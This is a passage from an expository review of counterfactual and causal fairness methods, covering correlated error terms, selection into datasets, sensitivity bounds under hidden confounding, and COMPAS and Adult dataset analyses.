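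The fitted equation is G = 1.5A plus a residual, so a person with A = 0 and G = 2 has a residual of 2. With A = 1 and the same district, this person's grade would have been 3 and the residual 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. The residual falls by 0.5 for everyone who moves from A = 0 to A = 1 and rises by 0.5 for everyone who moves the other way. If the predictor gives the residual a weight of one, every prediction changes by 0.5 and the CFU is 0.25.

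The school could not detect this in its records, because the residuals have the same average in both groups. The 2019 tools would not detect it either, because Model B keeps every error term independent of A.

### Forbidding only one path

Correlated error terms do cause unfairness under path-specific fairness. In the earlier example, the true equation for the test score was L = 2A + 3G + ε_L, and Model A estimated the coefficients of A and G as 1.5 and 3.5.

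Suppose the school allows A to affect G, and L through G, and forbids only A's direct effect on L. Its predictor can then use the recorded G and Model A's residual for L, which is L − 1.5A − 3.5G. We test the predictor by changing A from 0 to 1 in the equation for L alone, leaving G as it was. L rises by 2 but Model A subtracts only 1.5, so half a point of the forbidden effect remains in the residual. Model A's error in the coefficient for G no longer cancels it, because G stays the same.

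In general, the remaining part is p(s_L/s_G) times A's effect on G. It grows in proportion to the correlation p, so a sensitivity analysis based on p is informative here.

Correlated error terms also do harm if A has no direct effect on L and Model A omits the arrow from A to L. Kilbertus and colleagues set this case aside because the data could then reveal the correlation.

### Selection into the dataset

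In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) noted that almost every model they found in this literature assumes that the error terms are independent of A and that A shares no cause with the other variables. Together these assumptions imply ignorability, meaning that the grades people would have had with a given value of A follow the same distribution in both groups. Medical researchers obtain this property by randomising who gets a treatment.

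Ignorability is a strange assumption to make about law school applicants. It implies that if the male applicants had been born female, all of them would still have gone to college, taken the admission test and applied, and their grades as a group would match those of the actual female applicants. Fawkes and colleagues point out that most men at college in the 1950s would almost certainly not have been there had they been born female. They also imagine an applicant with a disability that halves their study time. Someone who reaches law school despite this would probably have been exceptional without the disability, but under the usual model they would have been only an average applicant.

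Selection can cause this failure even if sex is random at birth. Suppose women and men are each split equally among ability levels 1, 2 and 3, and grades equal ability except that discrimination lowers every woman's grade by one point. Men then have grades of 1, 2 and 3, and women have 0, 1 and 2. If only people with a grade of at least 1 apply, the women who apply average 1.5 and the men average 2. A model fitted to the applicants finds a gap of only half a point, so it corrects for half of the discrimination, and a predictor built on its residuals still rates every woman too low.

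Fawkes and colleagues derive a strict condition that selection must meet for a model with independent error terms to give the right counterfactuals. Switching people's sex must multiply their chance of being in the dataset by the same factor whatever their grades, and that factor must equal the ratio of the two groups' overall selection rates. In the invented example, two-thirds of women and all men apply, so switching a woman to a man would have to multiply her chance of applying by 1.5. That is impossible for a woman with a grade of 1, who is already certain to apply.

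This reasoning gives a test for real data. The Adult dataset, a standard benchmark for predicting income, contains 48,842 people from the 1994 US census database. Women are 33% of the dataset and were 50.9% of the population, so their selection rate relative to men's is

(0.33 × 0.491) / (0.67 × 0.509) = 0.475.

If any type of woman had more than a 47.5% chance of inclusion, no model of the usual kind can have the right counterfactuals. The dataset's compilers kept everyone in the census records who met fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours, so women who met them were certain to be included. The test therefore rejects every such model, provided that sex is as good as random in the whole population.

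The limit for the law school data is about 0.79, as calculated in the paper's appendix, and no fixed rule makes anyone certain to be included. The test is inconclusive for these data, and passing it would not be evidence that the model is right. The objection to the law school model is more general, that the chance of applying depends on grades.

Fawkes and colleagues left race out of this formal analysis because they did not accept ignorability for race even in the general population. A child's race is correlated with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood from birth. Adding the parents' race to the model only moves the problem back a generation. This objection applies to both of the 2019 paper's case studies, which concern race, even without selection.

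### What remains if the counterfactuals are wrong

A predictor that is counterfactually fair under one of these models still satisfies demographic parity, meaning that its scores have the same distribution for women and men. According to the model, switching the sex of all the women would give them the same distribution of grades, and therefore of scores, as the men. The switch does not change any woman's score, so the two score distributions must already match. Fawkes and colleagues argue that demographic parity may be all the method delivers when the model's counterfactuals are wrong.

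Demographic parity can conflict with counterfactual fairness. In the invented example, the women who apply have an average ability of 2.5 and the men 2. A predictor that scored true ability would be counterfactually fair and would rate the women higher on average. The theorem shows that the causal argument for the usual predictor's fairness no longer holds, but not how unfair that predictor is.

A regulator who gave up on causal criteria and compared statistics between groups instead could still be misled by flawed data. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) tested how well such comparisons withstand mislabelled outcomes, selection, and the effects of an organisation's other policies, such as the interest rates a bank sets. They used three types of classifier on 14 datasets and found that small flaws were often enough to make an assessment uninformative. On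 the Adult data, with up to 5% of labels wrong and 5% of the population missing, the violation of equalized odds, which compares error rates between groups, could be as large as the measure allows. Demographic parity was the most robust measure because it does not depend on the true outcomes. The study assumes a causal graph of how each flaw arises, but not an additive noise model.

### Bounds when hidden causes affect A

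Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) developed a sensitivity analysis for hidden causes that affect A in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*. Their example is a model that predicts prison sentences from a defendant's race, criminal history and other facts. They split the difference between groups into three parts. The direct effect runs from race to the sentence, the indirect effect runs through criminal history, and the spurious effect comes from causes that race and the sentence share. A fair predictor should keep all three close to zero.

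Hidden causes may link A to the outcome, to intermediate variables such as criminal history, or to the recorded background variables. A number Γ ≥ 1 limits their strength, and Γ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding. If Γ = 2 and comparable people are split evenly between the groups, a hidden trait can be at most a third more or less common in one group than among all comparable people.

Schröder and colleagues first rewrite each effect as a combination of simpler quantities, some of which the data determine. They then find the highest and lowest values the remaining quantities could take for a given Γ, which gives an interval that contains the true effect if Γ is large enough. To build a predictor, they train a neural network to be accurate while keeping the worst end of each interval within a chosen limit.

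They list three differences from the 2019 paper. They study causal fairness, which limits A's influence along separate paths, instead of counterfactual fairness. They allow hidden causes that affect A, whereas the 2019 paper allows them only between the other variables. They also do not require an additive noise model. Their method still assumes the arrows between recorded variables are known. It also protects individuals less, because it uses effects averaged over groups, and large changes in opposite directions can cancel.

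They compared three predictors in their main table, using simulated data in which a hidden variable affects both A and the outcome. The last column comes from an appendix and measures accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

| Training | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect | Accuracy (ROC AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy only | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0.82 |
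| To be fair if nothing is hidden | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| To be fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.76 |

Most of the improvement in the indirect effect came from ordinary fairness training. Worst-case training did more for the direct effect, but the results varied between the five runs. For the predictor in the middle row, the standard deviation of the direct effect was 0.05, about as large as the effect itself.

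Accuracy fell much more at the next level of confounding, from 0.80 to 0.52, when Schröder and colleagues switched from ordinary fairness training to worst-case training. That is barely better than guessing, which is fair only because it uses no information about the person.

They also predicted sentence lengths for drug offenders in a US survey of prisoners. The ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the worst-case model predicted similar lengths for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in these records, so the comparison cannot show how much unfairness the method removed.

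### COMPAS and the choice of causal graph

Two later studies of the same Broward County court records reached very different conclusions about race, partly because they made opposite assumptions about hidden causes. The records include COMPAS scores, which are commercial ratings of a defendant's risk of reoffending.

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) allow hidden causes that affect A and drop the additive noise model, but require every recorded variable to be categorical. They prove that a hidden variable with a limited number of states can reproduce both the data and the fairness measure. For four yes-or-no variables, 17 states are enough. Their algorithm repeatedly draws hidden states and equations that fit the data, computes the fairness measure each time, and reports the interval containing the middle 95% of the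 results.

The table gives their intervals for the chance of a COMPAS score above 5 out of 10, in percentage points.

| Attribute | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race (other to African-American) | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 |
| Age (under 30 to over 30; direct effect reversed) | 3.3 to 45.1 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 |
| Sex (female to male) | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

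The zeros for race follow from the causal graph, which Rho and colleagues obtained from a discovery algorithm and their own background assumptions. The graph has no causal path from race to the score, so COMPAS automatically passes the test for counterfactual fairness, even though African-American defendants were 25 percentage points more likely to get a high score. Rho and colleagues argue that this spurious effect should still count as unfair. The wide intervals for age and sex also show that the data may determine little once hidden causes are allowed.

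In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) rule out hidden variables and vary the graph. They point out that the 2019 paper instead fixes the graph and varies the hidden confounding. To vary the graph, they resample the data many times, run a discovery algorithm on each sample, and collect all the graphs it finds. They then fit linear equations to every graph and count how many predictions change when A changes.

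For the Broward County records, they constrained the algorithm so that no other variable could cause race, age or sex, and it returned 352 graphs. They trained three classifiers to predict reoffending, then changed white defendants' race to African-American. Depending on the classifier, 27% to 42% of predictions of no reoffending switched to reoffending.

The studies tested different predictors and treated hidden causes differently, so their results need not agree. Rho and colleagues can attribute the association between race and criminal record to a hidden cause, whereas Valério and colleagues have to explain it with arrows between recorded variables.

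A narrow interval in the second method can mislead. In a simulation, Valério and colleagues found that 58% of one classifier's negative predictions switched when A could affect both features. When they forbade one arrow from A, the figure fell to 0.4%, with an interval of 0 to 7%. The interval shows only how closely the permitted graphs agree, so an analyst who forbids an arrow that really exists could be confident in a wrong answer.

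Practical tools do not yet routinely check for hidden confounding. In *CausalFairnessInAction*, Mahajan presents an open-source library from Amazon that computes counterfactual fairness for the Adult, COMPAS and law school data. The paper lists sensitivity analysis as a future extension.

### Correlations and compliance rulings

Research outside fairness also expresses confounding as a correlation between error terms, as the 2019 paper does. In *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows*, Balgi, Braun and colleagues (2025) keep the correlation but drop the additive noise model. They convert the error terms of a treatment and an outcome to a normal scale and fix the correlation between them. A neural network then learns how the error terms produce the recorded values. Repeating this for different correlations shows how the treatment's average effect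 changes, including the correlation at which hidden confounding would explain the whole association.

They applied the method to International Monetary Fund programmes and child poverty, using records of 1.9 million children in 67 countries. The estimated effect on an eight-point poverty scale ranged from −1.73 to 2.11 depending on the correlation, and was zero at a correlation of only 0.04. Experts who believed the correlation was between 0.47 and 0.64 would conclude that the programmes reduced poverty by 0.96 to 1.44 points.

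If A replaced the treatment, the correlation would represent a hidden cause shared by A and a feature, which Model B excludes. Balgi and colleagues do not make this substitution. Their curve shows a population average, so a fairness version would also need a measure of how individual predictions change.

Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose using sensitivity curves to support compliance rulings. A lender would publish a causal graph in advance and mark each path from A as allowed or forbidden. An auditor would then calculate the share of decisions that change when A changes along forbidden paths only, which the proposal limits to 5%.

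The sensitivity analysis, inspired by the 2019 paper, keeps the published graph fixed, replaces the correlation with a hidden yes-or-no cause, and recalculates this share as that cause gets stronger. Kilbertus and colleagues ask how unfair an apparently fair predictor could be, while Kareem and Çeliktaş ask whether hidden confounding could explain away apparent discrimination, much as Cornfield asked whether it could explain away the link between smoking and lung cancer.

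In a simulation of direct discrimination against women, 43% of loan decisions changed. Even with the strongest hidden cause tested, the lower end of the 95% interval was about 21%, so the ruling was still non-compliance. For 1,000 real German credit records, the estimate was 20% and the lower end never fell below 17%. These results are hard to interpret because the paper specifies the hidden cause's strength but not which variables it affects.

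The published graph is a greater weakness. When Kareem and Çeliktaş deleted the direct arrow from sex to the loan decision, the measured share fell from 43% to 1.2%. A lender that left out this arrow, by mistake or on purpose, would pass the audit.
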